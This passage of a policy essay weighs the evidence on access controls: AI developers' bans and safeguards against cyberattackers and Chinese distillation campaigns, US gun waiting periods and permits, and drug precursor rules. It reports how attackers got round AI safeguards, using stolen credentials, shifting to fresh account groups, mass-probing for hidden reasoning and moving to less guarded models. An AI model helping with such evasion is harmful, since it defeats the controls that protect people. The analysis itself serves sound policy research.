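- A Chinese-speaking group, at least two of them undergraduates, that targeted about fifty organisations. One of its automated projects produced more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month.
- A French-speaking activist, working alone, who got inside at least 14 of 42 targets linked to European politics.

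None of these operations depended on a new kind of attack. According to Anthropic, AI replaced labour, so one person could run a campaign that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. This is the investigators' judgement, since nobody can observe the same campaign without AI. A year before Anthropic, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had similarly concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and gain no new offensive capability from OpenAI's models.

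Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, or about 8% of the variation). Most of these people were still preparing attacks, with 69% using Claude to develop malware or other tools and only 6.5% using it to move through a network they had already entered.

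### How the record is biased

All of this evidence comes from the companies that did the blocking, and they choose what to publish. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable ones it found. Guru and colleagues picked accounts with enough detail to analyse. Both choices make misuse look more dramatic than it usually is. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

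The reports probably also make bans look more final than they are. A developer sees only its own service, so it can't tell whether a banned hacker has retired, moved to a competitor or come back under a name that nobody recognises. Attackers who avoided closed models from the start don't appear in the reports.

Developers also have a commercial interest in showing that their safeguards work. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable and most heavily guarded models. The safeguards may have deterred attackers, or attackers may have used those models undetected. There is outside evidence about some of the attacks. Microsoft, for example, published its own account of one of the Russian group's methods in July 2026. But usually only the developer can see what the model contributed. Developers' reports can establish that a kind of misuse happens, but they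 are a poor guide to how common it is.

### Saxe's argument against restriction

The security researcher Joshua Saxe has made a compact case that restricting models does little to stop skilled attackers. Saxe's *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), published on 1 July, makes three claims about them:

1. A skilled team with resources can already break into any organisation it wants using traditional techniques.
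2. Attackers already have powerful open-weight models, which are only a few months behind closed ones and which they can retrain to be more useful for attacks.
3. Attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams monitor those services and block them.

Saxe adds that defenders have more to gain from AI because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. If he is right, restricting closed models hinders attackers only slightly while depriving defenders of a lot. He wants developers to offer their best cyber capabilities widely, "with monitoring, abuse detection, and rapid response". Monitoring and bans are access controls too, so he objects to withholding capabilities rather than to all controls.

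A skilled team with weeks to spend can plausibly break into a given organisation without AI. In Yu and colleagues' study, which tested individuals, 17 of the 20 found nothing in the internal network within eight hours without AI, though most had years of practice or the equivalent in independent work. Even when a team can get in without AI, the harm also depends on how many organisations it attacks, and AI can raise that number. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal crew works 240 days a year and needs ten days per victim. It can attack 24 organisations a year. If AI cuts the work to four days per victim, it can attack 60, so a control that took the AI away would spare 36 organisations a year.

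**They have open-weight models.** The penetration testers' results support Saxe's point, because a cheap model without the strictest safeguards was enough to produce large gains. Open-weight models trail closed ones by an amount that has to be measured and that changes with each release. But some attackers evidently think the best closed models are worth extra trouble. One Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic tracked attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model.

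Skilled attackers do not always avoid monitored AI services. Russian spies, professional extortionists and a Chinese-speaking espionage group all built much of their work around Claude, which Anthropic monitors. State-linked users have also put sensitive material into ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also had it edit status reports on other covert operations.

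Part of the explanation may be that monitoring takes time to catch people, especially those using someone else's access. The French-speaking activist worked for a month with credentials stolen from Anthropic's customers, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's credentials for about three weeks. Attackers who expect to finish before they are caught may accept the risk of a ban.

A weaker version of Saxe's claim still holds. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers often use several models and may use different ones at different stages of an operation. They could do the most incriminating work on a model that nobody monitors and everything else on the best one available. The threat reports cannot show what share of skilled attackers do this, or how many use no closed model at all.

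The failure of the third claim partly weakens Saxe's policy and partly supports it. If skilled attackers do use monitored services, then restricting those services takes away something the attackers want, contrary to what Saxe says. But the monitoring he favours also catches real attackers, and driving them elsewhere would deprive developers of a source of intelligence.

Saxe also argues that the crisis restrictionists warned of has not arrived. He cites threat reports from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as evidence that AI has so far mostly improved existing tactics. Anthropic's September report, published after his essay, supports his point about tactics but is less reassuring about scale, because familiar attacks do more damage when one person can carry out dozens of them.

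### Distillation by Chinese developers

Companies seeking training data made the largest known effort to get around access controls. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

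Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and it tries to hide their full reasoning, which is especially valuable for training. In its September report, Anthropic gives the number of exchanges with Claude that it attributes to each company.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Known accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two groups |
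| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one operation |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

Banning a single account probably does little to slow an organisation of this size. At its peak, Alibaba's operation ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, so closing one would have removed about 0.03% of its capacity. Anthropic therefore tries to link accounts to the organisation behind them and close them together. When it closed Alibaba's first group of accounts, the company quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

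A large organisation can also justify many failed attempts, because it can reuse whatever works many times. One company made more than 12,000 test requests for Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's safeguards stopped the vast majority, but the company then used what had worked to make a huge number of further requests, so the failures added little effort to each one. The same number of failures would add far more effort per answer for a small criminal crew that needs only a few.

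Stronger safeguards led one company, Zhipu, to switch targets. It tried to distil the hacking abilities of Fable but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's top model because its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public.

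Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not illegal in itself, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict using it to build competing models. But that does not settle whether these companies used thousands of false accounts to get the data. Reuters' sources disagree about how much distillation mattered. One US official said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The US government and Anthropic, which competes with these companies, both have an interest in promoting the official's view.

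Anthropic's own research found that distillation can pass on dangerous biological and cyber capabilities even when the exchanges copied from the original model contain little about those subjects, and that the original model's safeguards do not carry over. If the company that distils a model then publishes its own model's weights, attackers who could never have done the distillation themselves also benefit, even if access controls block them from the original model.

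### What being blocked costs

How much a block hinders an attacker depends on what the control takes away. The evidence on refusals comes from the RAND trial, in which half of the participants with AI were refused at least once. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-up messages. Aguirre and colleagues say this made participants less efficient but do not report how much time they lost. A few extra messages are a minor inconvenience for a professional.

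Losing an account can delay an attacker somewhat longer, though the few known cases suggest days rather than months. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude, some of them doing research that could make a virus more dangerous. The operator was back within days, and the platform then used more permissive models for the biology requests that Claude would refuse. A covert influence operation, probably Russian, also returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI acted against it. These cases are subject to the bias already described, since developers lose sight of the people who don't come back.

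Controls on the strongest capabilities have hindered attackers more, because attackers who got around them still ended up with something worse. A researcher who had disguised their location and was working on dangerous forms of bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the better ones blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help, far less than a stronger model could have given. Zhipu had to settle for other models. The criminal who wanted the unreleased Claude model never got it.

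These examples contradict the strong form of the claim but count less against the weak form. An unreleased model is eventually released or equalled by another, so the criminal may only have to wait. Money will rarely be the obstacle, since the same person had demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data from a single break-in.

Exposure may harm attackers more than losing an account, because they can replace the account within days but cannot take back what it revealed. Anthropic's investigators worked out that two members of the Chinese-speaking group were computing students at a university in Hunan, and that one was interviewing for a job in offensive security. The investigators shared the findings of their investigations with authorities and other companies, and in some cases with the victims.

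## Firearm controls: waiting periods, permits and illegal markets

Some of the people whom AI developers banned in 2026 returned within days. A delay that short can still prevent harm if the person's anger or despair passes in the meantime, or if they never wanted access very much. Researchers can study this effect in American gun laws, because states have imposed and sometimes removed short delays for gun buyers over more than fifty years, and death records cover the periods that followed.

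Researchers have mostly studied three kinds of law:

- A waiting period makes the buyer wait a set number of days before collecting the gun. It delays everyone and rejects nobody. *Trends and Disparities* counts six states and the District of Columbia with a wait for all guns in January 2024 and four more with a wait for some types.
- A background check searches official records for anything that bars the buyer from owning a gun, such as a serious conviction. Federal law requires licensed dealers to run one, and it normally takes minutes, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*. Private sellers are exempt, though 21 states and the District of Columbia extend checks to most private handgun sales.
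- A permit-to-purchase law makes the buyer get a licence first, usually from the police or another public authority. It combines a check with a delay, and it puts the buyer in front of officials before any sale.

### The estimate of 17% fewer gun homicides

The best-known result on waiting periods comes from Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*. They collected every change in state handgun waiting periods from 1970 to 2014. Forty-four states, counting the District of Columbia, had one at some point, typically of two to seven days. Luca and colleagues then compared how gun deaths changed in states that adopted a wait with how they changed over the same years elsewhere. In simplified form, their model is:

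log(death rate) = state effect + year effect + β × waiting period + γ × background check + other factors

The state effect absorbs lasting differences between states, and the year effect absorbs national trends. The other factors include income, poverty, alcohol consumption and the age of the population. β is the remaining change associated with having a waiting period. For gun homicides, β was −0.186, or about 17% fewer deaths, which is 36 fewer a year in an average state. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly a 5% to 28% reduction.

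Homicides without guns did not change significantly, so would-be killers do not seem to have switched to other weapons.

A state might adopt a waiting period because its crime rate is already changing, which would bias the comparison. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at 1990 to 1998, when Congress imposed waiting periods on many states. The Brady Act, in force from February 1994, required background checks on handguns sold by dealers and gave local police five business days to carry them out. It gave nineteen states a waiting period they would not otherwise have had, until a national instant check replaced it in November 1998. For these years, Luca and colleagues again estimated 17% fewer gun homicides.

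If the figure is right, existing waiting periods were preventing about 750 gun homicides a year, and extending them to every state would prevent another 910. That would be a large effect for a delay of a few days that doesn't bar anyone from owning a gun.

The suicide results are weaker than the homicide results. The main models show 7% to 11% fewer gun suicides over the full period and 6% fewer in the Brady years. But when Luca and colleagues allowed each state its own long-run trend and kept the full set of controls, the reduction shrank to about 1%, indistinguishable from zero, and suicides by other means appeared to rise. The same test still showed a reduction in homicides of about 12%. *The Case for Handgun Waiting Period Legislation*, a 2020 memo to Vermont legislators by the same researchers, Malhotra, Poliquin and Luca, repeats the figure of 7% to 11% for suicides without mentioning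 the smaller estimate.

### Reasons to think 17% is too high

The Brady Act makes it hard to isolate the effect of waiting periods, because all 19 states that got a new waiting period also got new background checks. To separate the two effects, the model relies on eight states that got the checks without a new waiting period. Without a control for background checks, the estimated reduction in gun homicides for the Brady years falls to about 10% and is no longer statistically significant.

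The timing also makes the effect of waiting periods harder to isolate, because homicide fell across the United States in the 1990s, and faster in some places than others. Luca and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for policing tactics, drug use or lead exposure, any of which might have changed unevenly between states. In their year-by-year estimates, gun homicides were already falling slightly in the two years before a waiting period began, though the decline is well within the margin of error.

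The estimate also depends heavily on large states. The main models weight states by population, and the estimate is smaller when every state counts equally. Dropping any one state never reverses the sign, but Pennsylvania and Florida make the estimated effect larger. The study counts some permit systems as waiting periods because they also delay purchases, but adding a separate control for permits leaves the estimate about the same.

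Nearly every study of this kind is also limited because there are only 50 states, they often pass several gun laws at once, and homicide is statistically rare. Murphy and Morral (2026), in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*, point out that under these conditions a study can easily miss a real effect, and that statistically significant effects tend to be overstated. Later work therefore tends to reduce large, significant estimates.

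Later work found a smaller effect than the earlier estimate of a 17% reduction in gun homicides. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) used a different method on data up to 2019. Its model predicts each state's deaths from that state's recent past, then compares the prediction with actual deaths in the five years after a law takes effect. For waiting periods, gun homicides were 0.99 times the expected level, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.14. A 17% reduction would be 0.83, which is outside that interval. The model assumes that no single gun law is likely to change deaths by more than about 20%, which pulls its estimates towards no effect. Even so, a true effect of 17% would be hard to reconcile with these data.

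RAND, where Schell and colleagues work, has also spent a decade reviewing other researchers' studies. It rates the evidence for each effect of each law as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive. These ratings reflect confidence that a law has an effect, not the size of the effect. The final edition (RAND, 2026), published in January, covers 207 studies. According to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026), it finds moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce total homicides and gun suicides, but only limited evidence that they reduce gun homicides. The stronger rating for total homicides is odd, since any reduction should come mainly from gun homicides. The difference probably reflects which outcomes the studies measured.

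Waiting periods probably prevent some homicides. The 17% estimate is the highest the evidence supports, and the true effect could be a small fraction of it.

### Suicide, and what happens near a state border

A delay should matter most for suicide, because a suicidal crisis often passes. Substitution also matters less, because someone who turns to another method is more likely to survive. Attempts with a gun are far more often fatal than attempts by other common means, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*.

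Four newer studies use different methods. *Do Gun‐Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (Arnold and Priestley, 2025) uses deaths by county rather than by state. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) also uses counties, but goes back to 1959 and includes states that repealed a waiting period as well as states that adopted one. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* (Powell, 2026) studies only Wisconsin's repeal of its 48-hour wait for handguns in June 2015. No weighted average of other states matched Wisconsin's record well, so Powell mostly used averages that included Wisconsin to match other states, chiefly Iowa and Indiana, and measured how far those averages rose above the states' actual figures after the repeal. The fourth study, by Goh and colleagues, compared state laws and suicide rates from 1981 to 2024, according to Psychiatric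 News' *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry*.

| Study | Years | Change in gun suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | 1970–2014 | 7–11% lower with a wait; about 1% lower after allowing for state trends |
| Schell and colleagues | 1981–2019 | 2% lower (range: 9% lower to 6% higher) |
| Arnold and Priestley | 1991–2019 | About 5% lower |
| Hadah and colleagues | 1959–2019 | 12% lower after adoption; 4.5% higher after repeal |
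| Powell | 2002–2019 | About 30% higher after Wisconsin's repeal (handguns only) |
| Goh and colleagues, in Psychiatric News | 1981–2024 | 13% lower |

The larger estimates are less reliable. Powell's estimate covers one state and averages several comparisons, and the results of those with substantial weight differ about sixfold. Goh and colleagues' study was a cross-sectional comparison of states. States with strict gun laws usually have fewer guns to begin with, so the effect of low ownership can look like an effect of the law.

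Hadah and colleagues acknowledge problems with their result. Suicides without guns rose by 12.6% after repeals. Waiting periods have no obvious way of preventing those, so something else was probably changing in the same states. The subgroup figures are also hard to believe. The paper reports 0.92 fewer gun suicides per 100,000 people overall but 14.4 fewer per 100,000 white people. White people are a majority of the population, so a fall that large among them should have produced a far larger fall overall. In an August 2025 version of the paper, Hadah and Compta estimated the overall reduction at 0.5 per 100,000, so the estimate nearly doubled between drafts.

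That leaves a reduction of perhaps a few per cent in gun suicides, a small share of a large number of deaths. Nearly every estimate shows a reduction.

Arnold and Priestley found no statistically significant fall in suicides in counties within 50 miles of a state with no waiting period. The whole reduction came from counties farther away. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026) therefore concludes that a regional or national wait would work better than a patchwork of state laws.

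Driving across the border to buy a gun can be only part of the explanation, because federal law generally stops people from buying handguns outside their home state. Anyone who crossed would have had to buy a rifle or shotgun, or find a seller who ignored the rule. Still, if an hour's drive is enough to cancel the effect of a waiting period, the delay must work on people who will not go far out of their way to get a gun.

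### Permits compared with background checks alone

A background check that takes minutes gives nobody time to cool off, so it can work only by turning away people legally barred from owning guns and by discouraging them from trying to buy them.

Researchers disagree about whether background checks on gun buyers reduce homicides. Luca and colleagues, who needed to separate the effect of checks from that of waiting periods, found no detectable effect of dealer checks on gun homicides. Schell and colleagues looked at dealer and private-sale checks together. Their best estimate was 7% more gun homicides, but the interval ran from 7% fewer to 23% more, too wide to show whether the checks raised or lowered the number. Knopov and colleagues, using data from 1991 to 2016, found homicide rates 11% lower under laws that require checks on all sales, with an interval from 3% to 19%. The review *Racial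 and ethnic differences in the effects of state firearm laws* judged that estimate sounder than the others it examined. RAND's final review, as Napoletano summarises it, finds moderate evidence that dealer checks reduce gun homicides and that extending them to private sales reduces total homicides.

Part of the disagreement comes from grouping different laws together. Some laws require background checks only for sales by dealers. Requiring checks for all sales partly closes the gap this leaves, but enforcement varies. If prohibited buyers can still find private sellers who don't run checks, the law mainly shifts their purchases to those sellers.

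Permits look more effective than background checks alone in studies that compare the two directly. *Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide in 4 US States* (McCourt et al., 2020) estimated that gun homicides fell by 28% after Connecticut introduced permits and rose by 47% after Missouri abolished them. It found no consistent benefit in Maryland and Pennsylvania, which extended background checks without adding permits at the same time.

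Those very large effects each come from a single state. Knopov and colleagues' estimate for permits was almost identical to their estimate for checks on all sales, but only two states in their data had changed their permit laws. Missouri's homicide rate in particular could have risen for other reasons. RAND says its latest review has increased confidence that permits reduce homicides, but Napoletano reports that the rating is still only "limited", one step below the rating for background checks.

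Permits may do more than background checks by deterring straw buyers, people with clean records who buy guns for friends with convictions. A straw buyer has little to fear from a check that takes a few minutes at a shop counter. Applying to the police in person, sometimes with fingerprints, adds delay and a greater risk of exposure for both the straw buyer and the eventual user. No study has isolated this effect, so it remains a hypothesis.

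### Where criminals get their guns

All these laws act on people who buy guns through lawful channels, and most armed criminals do not. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics asks prisoners about it directly. In its 2016 survey, which Alper and Glaze (2019) report in *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes*, about a fifth of prisoners said they had a gun with them during their offence. Of those:

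- 43% had got it on the street or in the underground market
- 25% had got it from a relative or friend, or as a gift
- 10% had bought it from a shop, pawnbroker, gun show or other retail source
- 6% had stolen it

Most of the others had found the gun or used one that somebody else brought.

The retail share was higher in earlier rounds of the survey. Harlow's *Firearm Use by Offenders* (2001) put it at 21% in 1991 and 14% in 1997. Over the same period, the share who got their guns from family and friends rose from 34% to 40%, nearly offsetting the drop. The Brady Act came in the middle of that period. The data don't establish that the law caused the shift, but they are consistent with offenders substituting family and friends for retailers.

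These answers also cast doubt on the 17% estimate. If only 10% to 21% of armed offenders bought their own guns from a retailer, a waiting period is unlikely to have prevented 17% of gun homicides just by making killers wait. Even at 21%, the 1991 share, it would have had to stop about four in five retail buyers. Prisoners are an imperfect stand-in for killers. For example, the survey leaves out people who killed a partner and then themselves, who may be more likely to have bought the gun legally. But a 17% reduction would probably also require waiting periods to reduce the supply of guns that reach offenders through friends and street dealers, an effect that is possible but that nobody has shown.

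The surveys do not prove that controls are useless against criminals. They record only the last person to hand over the gun, who may have got it from a straw buyer at a shop. They also cover only people who had a gun, so they miss anyone who wanted one for a robbery, failed to find one, and went unarmed or stayed at home. The surveys can therefore show how people got round the controls, but not how many tried and failed.

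### Buying a gun illegally in Chicago

*Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, Ludwig, Venkatesh and Braga, 2007) examines the illegal gun market in Chicago, which then banned most residents from owning handguns. Venkatesh, a sociologist, had spent years in a poor neighbourhood on the South Side and interviewed gang members, gun sellers, thieves, sex workers and teenagers. The paper also draws on surveys of people under arrest in 22 cities, and on police and death records.

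They found that the market worked badly, though they had expected guns to be easy to get in such a place. Buyers spent a long time looking for a seller and paid well above the legal price, often for poor-quality guns they couldn't test. Many went through brokers, who charged roughly $30 to $50 per sale, and 30% to 40% of the deals brokers attempted fell through. The exchange was dangerous because each side was meeting a stranger who might be armed, a thief or an informer.

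Cook and colleagues attribute the trouble to the trade being illegal, so nobody can advertise, and "thin", with few people buying or selling at any given time. Drugs are just as illegal, but users buy them repeatedly, which lets buyers and sellers find each other and build trust. A gun lasts for years, so a customer who needs only one has no regular supplier.

The frictions were much smaller for an established gang member than for a teenager with no gang connections. Gangs had the contacts to find guns and the reputation to discourage cheating. But their leaders cared about the drug business, which shootings disrupt, so they supplied guns mainly to members, usually as loans or rentals with conditions attached. This gave leaders some say over when members were armed.

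For *Sources of Guns to Dangerous People* (2015), Cook, Parker and Pollack interviewed 99 inmates of Chicago's Cook County Jail. Hardly any had bought their guns from a shop or stolen them. They relied on people they knew, and avoided strangers for fear of being robbed or of selling to an undercover officer. The police therefore deterred sales without having to catch every seller. Offenders who knew the right people could still get a gun, and most of these men had done so.

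It is less clear how much of this is due to gun laws. Chicago had few legal gun owners by American standards, and its police made guns a priority, so the market might have been thin even without the ban. A city surrounded by many privately owned guns would probably have a more active market. The study does establish that evading a control can be slow, expensive and risky even when many people succeed, and that a buyer's connections matter as much as his determination.

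### Home-made guns

A person who can make a gun at home doesn't need a dealer or a friend with connections. In the 2010s, American companies began selling kits of unfinished gun parts, which they treated as outside federal gun law. Buyers therefore faced no background check, and the finished guns had no serial numbers. Police call these weapons ghost guns because they can't be traced to a buyer.

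Police forces sent about 1,600 suspected home-made guns to the federal firearms agency, the ATF, for tracing in 2017, and more than 19,000 in 2021. From August 2022, a new ATF rule counted kits as firearms if people could readily turn them into working guns. The rule did not forbid making a gun at home, but it required manufacturers to add serial numbers and sellers to have a licence and check their buyers' backgrounds.

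Recoveries kept rising at first, but more slowly. The ATF counted about 25,800 in 2022 and about 27,500 in 2023. The count had more than doubled in 2021, then grew by a third in 2022 and by 7% in 2023. The rule may have cut off new supply while older guns kept turning up, since police may recover a weapon years after it was made. Growth might also have slowed without the rule. The counts depend on how many guns police forces recognise and send in, so they are a poor measure of a rule's effect over a single year.

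Manufacturers and gun owners challenged the rule in court, so its future was uncertain for much of that time. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The Court rejected the challengers' argument that the law could never cover kits, because at least some kits are close enough to a finished gun. It left open whether others are too incomplete to be covered.

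The rule added friction because kits pass through a seller whom the government can regulate. People can share digital designs for gun parts without going through such a seller. Some states, including New Jersey, prohibit giving these files to anyone who isn't a licensed manufacturer, but anyone who already has a copy can pass it on, as with the published weights of an AI model. Using the designs still takes equipment, materials and some skill, which may be obstacles for a casual user even if a ban fails to contain the files. I know of no good estimate of how much these state laws reduce home production.

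### Which buyers the controls affected

The closest look at who gives up when made to wait is Koenig and Schindler's *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides* (2023). It studies the nationwide surge in gun sales that followed the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School and lasted about six months, in late 2012 and early 2013. The paper compares states where people could take a handgun home at once with states where the law made them wait. Handgun sales rose less in the states with a delay, and the evidence suggests that the missing sales were mostly impulse purchases. Homicide rates in those states were also about 2% lower than in the others over the same months. The effect was strongest for killings in the home, according to Tilburg University's *Delay laws on firearms purchases save lives* (2021).

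An effect of this size is more believable than 17%, although the estimate covers only the consequences of one surge in demand. The buyers involved wanted a gun enough to go to a shop, but not enough to come back a few days later.

Schell and colleagues found a similar split when they combined related laws. Background checks, minimum ages and waiting periods, which restrict who can buy or own a gun, were together associated with 12% fewer gun suicides but no detectable change in gun homicides (ratio 1.02, interval 0.83 to 1.25). Laws about how people store, carry and use guns were associated with 20% fewer gun homicides. Restrictions on buying were therefore associated mainly with fewer suicides, the deaths in which the buyer is most likely to be acting in a passing crisis.

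Waiting periods and background checks do little about people who are already armed, such as someone in a crisis who keeps a pistol at home. According to RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), these controls mostly affect new purchases, and Americans already own hundreds of millions of guns.

Committed offenders with a gang or a well-connected relative could usually get a gun regardless of the law, and controls on retail sales barely affected them. Those without such contacts had to pay more, search longer and risk arrest, and some of their deals fell through. The Chicago researchers could count failed deals but not abandoned crimes, so the number of committed offenders the controls stopped is unknown.

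## Chemical precursor controls: who is stopped and who adapts

The effect of a control is easier to see in drug markets than in illegal gun markets. When producers run short of a chemical they need, the drug becomes more expensive or weaker, and hospitals soon admit fewer people who have taken it. Governments try to cause such shortages by controlling precursors, which are chemicals that have lawful uses but can also be made into drugs or explosives.

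Drug producers are harder to stop than most gun buyers. They run a business, so they need the chemical month after month and can pay to get round an obstacle. According to *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024), producers facing a shortage of a precursor can leave the business, switch to another chemical or method, or get the same chemical by smuggling or theft. Switching takes time, and in the meantime output falls, prices rise and people use less. A control can therefore prevent harm even if every producer eventually adapts. How much harm it prevents depends on the depth and length of the shortage.

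### Thirty-seven controls on drug precursors

*Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions. Most were laws, but two were closures of companies that diverted chemicals to drug producers. The reviewers judged 14 interventions effective and 23 ineffective. Twenty-three of the studies concern methamphetamine, and 20 come from the United States.

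The studies used eleven measures between them. They used price, purity, drug seizures, the number of illegal laboratories the police found and the share of a more potent form among seizures as signs of supply. They used arrests, other crime, drug tests, surveys and the ways people took the drug as signs of use, and hospital care, including treatment for addiction, as a sign of harm. Each measure can mislead by itself. For example, police may seize less of a drug because there is less of it, or because they are busy with something else.

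Both closures and five of the ten controls on wholesale trade worked, but only seven of the 25 controls on retail sales did. Even that count overstates the success of the retail controls, because several of the seven reduced the number of laboratories without any sign of a wider effect.

The effective controls lasted for anything from a few months to seven years or more.

| Control | Drug | Early effect | How long it lasted |
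|---|---|---|---|
| US wholesale rules, 1989 | Heroin | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2 to 5 years |
| The same rules | Cocaine | Price up 36% | 1 to 2 years |
| The same rules | Methamphetamine | California hospital admissions down 35% | Up to 3 years |
| US rules, 1997 | Methamphetamine | California hospital admissions down 53% | Rising again after a year, but still below the old level after eight |
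| US rule on a substitute chemical, 2006 | Cocaine | Price up 100%, use in the past year down 32% | Little or no recovery after 7 years |
| Closure of a Mexican company, 2007 | Methamphetamine | US use in the past month down 45% | Partial recovery by 2013 |

Giommoni and colleagues conclude that the effects of controls on methamphetamine usually fade fastest, within four months to two years. They suggest that its producers can change methods or relocate more easily than producers of heroin and cocaine. Their results include exceptions, such as the 1997 rules and the Mexican closure. A control also looks much shorter-lived if its effect is measured only until the market starts to recover, because full recovery can come much later.

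They found no evidence that users switched to other drugs.

### Why most of the controls failed

Giommoni and colleagues trace the failures to three causes:

- Some rules covered chemicals that producers were not using. A 2005 US rule on mixtures containing a heroin precursor had no measurable effect, probably because few producers used the mixtures. It may still have closed off a fallback.
- Some rules affected only small operations, which supplied too little of the market for their loss to matter.
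- Suppliers found other sources or routes. After the Czech Republic tightened its rules in 2009, the trade seems to have moved to better-organised groups that bought their chemicals in neighbouring countries.

Canada's experience suggests that a control can even help some illegal producers by removing their competitors. After the first two stages of Canada's 2003 rules, the purity of methamphetamine in the United States rose by about 15 percentage points. The reviewers attribute this to Mexican producers filling the gap left by Canadian ones. Hospital admissions in Canada also rose, by about a fifth after each of the last two stages. The rules may have changed who supplied the drug without reducing the total supply.

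When producers adapt, governments add to the list of controlled chemicals. According to Giommoni, most of the 26 North American measures he examined strengthened an earlier rule, closed a gap in it, or covered a chemical that producers had turned to because of it. For example, the 1989 rules restricted a chemical used to make cocaine, but the effect wore off within two years. In the early 2000s, US production and exports of a direct substitute surged. After the government restricted the substitute in 2006, the price of cocaine doubled and stayed high. If that result is right, the later rule's effect lasted longer because producers had no easy replacement left.

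Chemists can also design new precursors to fall outside the rules, and some of these have no lawful use. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (2026) describes how changes in drug markets have strained the EU's existing rules, which the European Commission wants to replace with a single regulation. Controls on nine more precursors apply from 18 September 2026, according to the EU's drugs agency (EUDA, 2026). The newest intervention in the Cardiff review dates from 2010, so the durations in it come from a time when producers had fewer ways to adapt.

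### How far to trust the large effects

Much of this evidence comes from James Cunningham and his colleagues, who wrote twelve studies of precursor controls, including those that found most of the large, long-lasting effects. Giommoni admires the work but has doubts about it because the team sometimes assumed that a rule took effect earlier than seems plausible and neglected other explanations for sudden changes in the market, and because similar rules had very different results.

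The 2006 cocaine result needs the most caution. The commentator Jonathan Caulkins called it "unprecedented and wholly unanticipated". Giommoni and colleagues propose checking whether other countries had shortages too. This is a good test because every country gets its cocaine from South America, so a US rule that disrupted production there should have reduced supply elsewhere as well. Until someone checks, a doubling of the price in one country is weak evidence that a chemical rule caused it.

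### Closing the large suppliers in 1995

In 1995 the US authorities shut down suppliers that were diverting chemicals to methamphetamine producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied what happened next in California. Giommoni and colleagues report their results as follows:

- The price rose by $70 (the review gives no unit) and stayed up for four months.
- Purity fell by 70 percentage points.
- Hospital admissions linked to the drug fell by 50%, and admissions for treatment by 35%.
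- Arrests for methamphetamine offences fell by 50%, and the share of arrested people who tested positive fell by 55%.

Purity, both kinds of admission and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months.

A federal law that tightened precursor controls also took effect in August 1995, and Cunningham's team credits it with an almost identical collapse. They estimate that California hospital admissions fell by 48%, arrests by 51% and nationwide purity by 68 points. The two teams were surely measuring the same event. The review counts both the closures and the law among its 14 successes, so the number of separate successes is probably lower. Either way, large producers lost their usual supply and took up to a year and a half to replace it fully.

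An effect that disappears in 18 months can still prevent a good deal of harm. Suppose admissions fall by half at once and then climb back in a straight line. The average reduction over the period is 25%, so the total prevented is:

0.25 × 18 months = 4.5 months' worth of ordinary admissions

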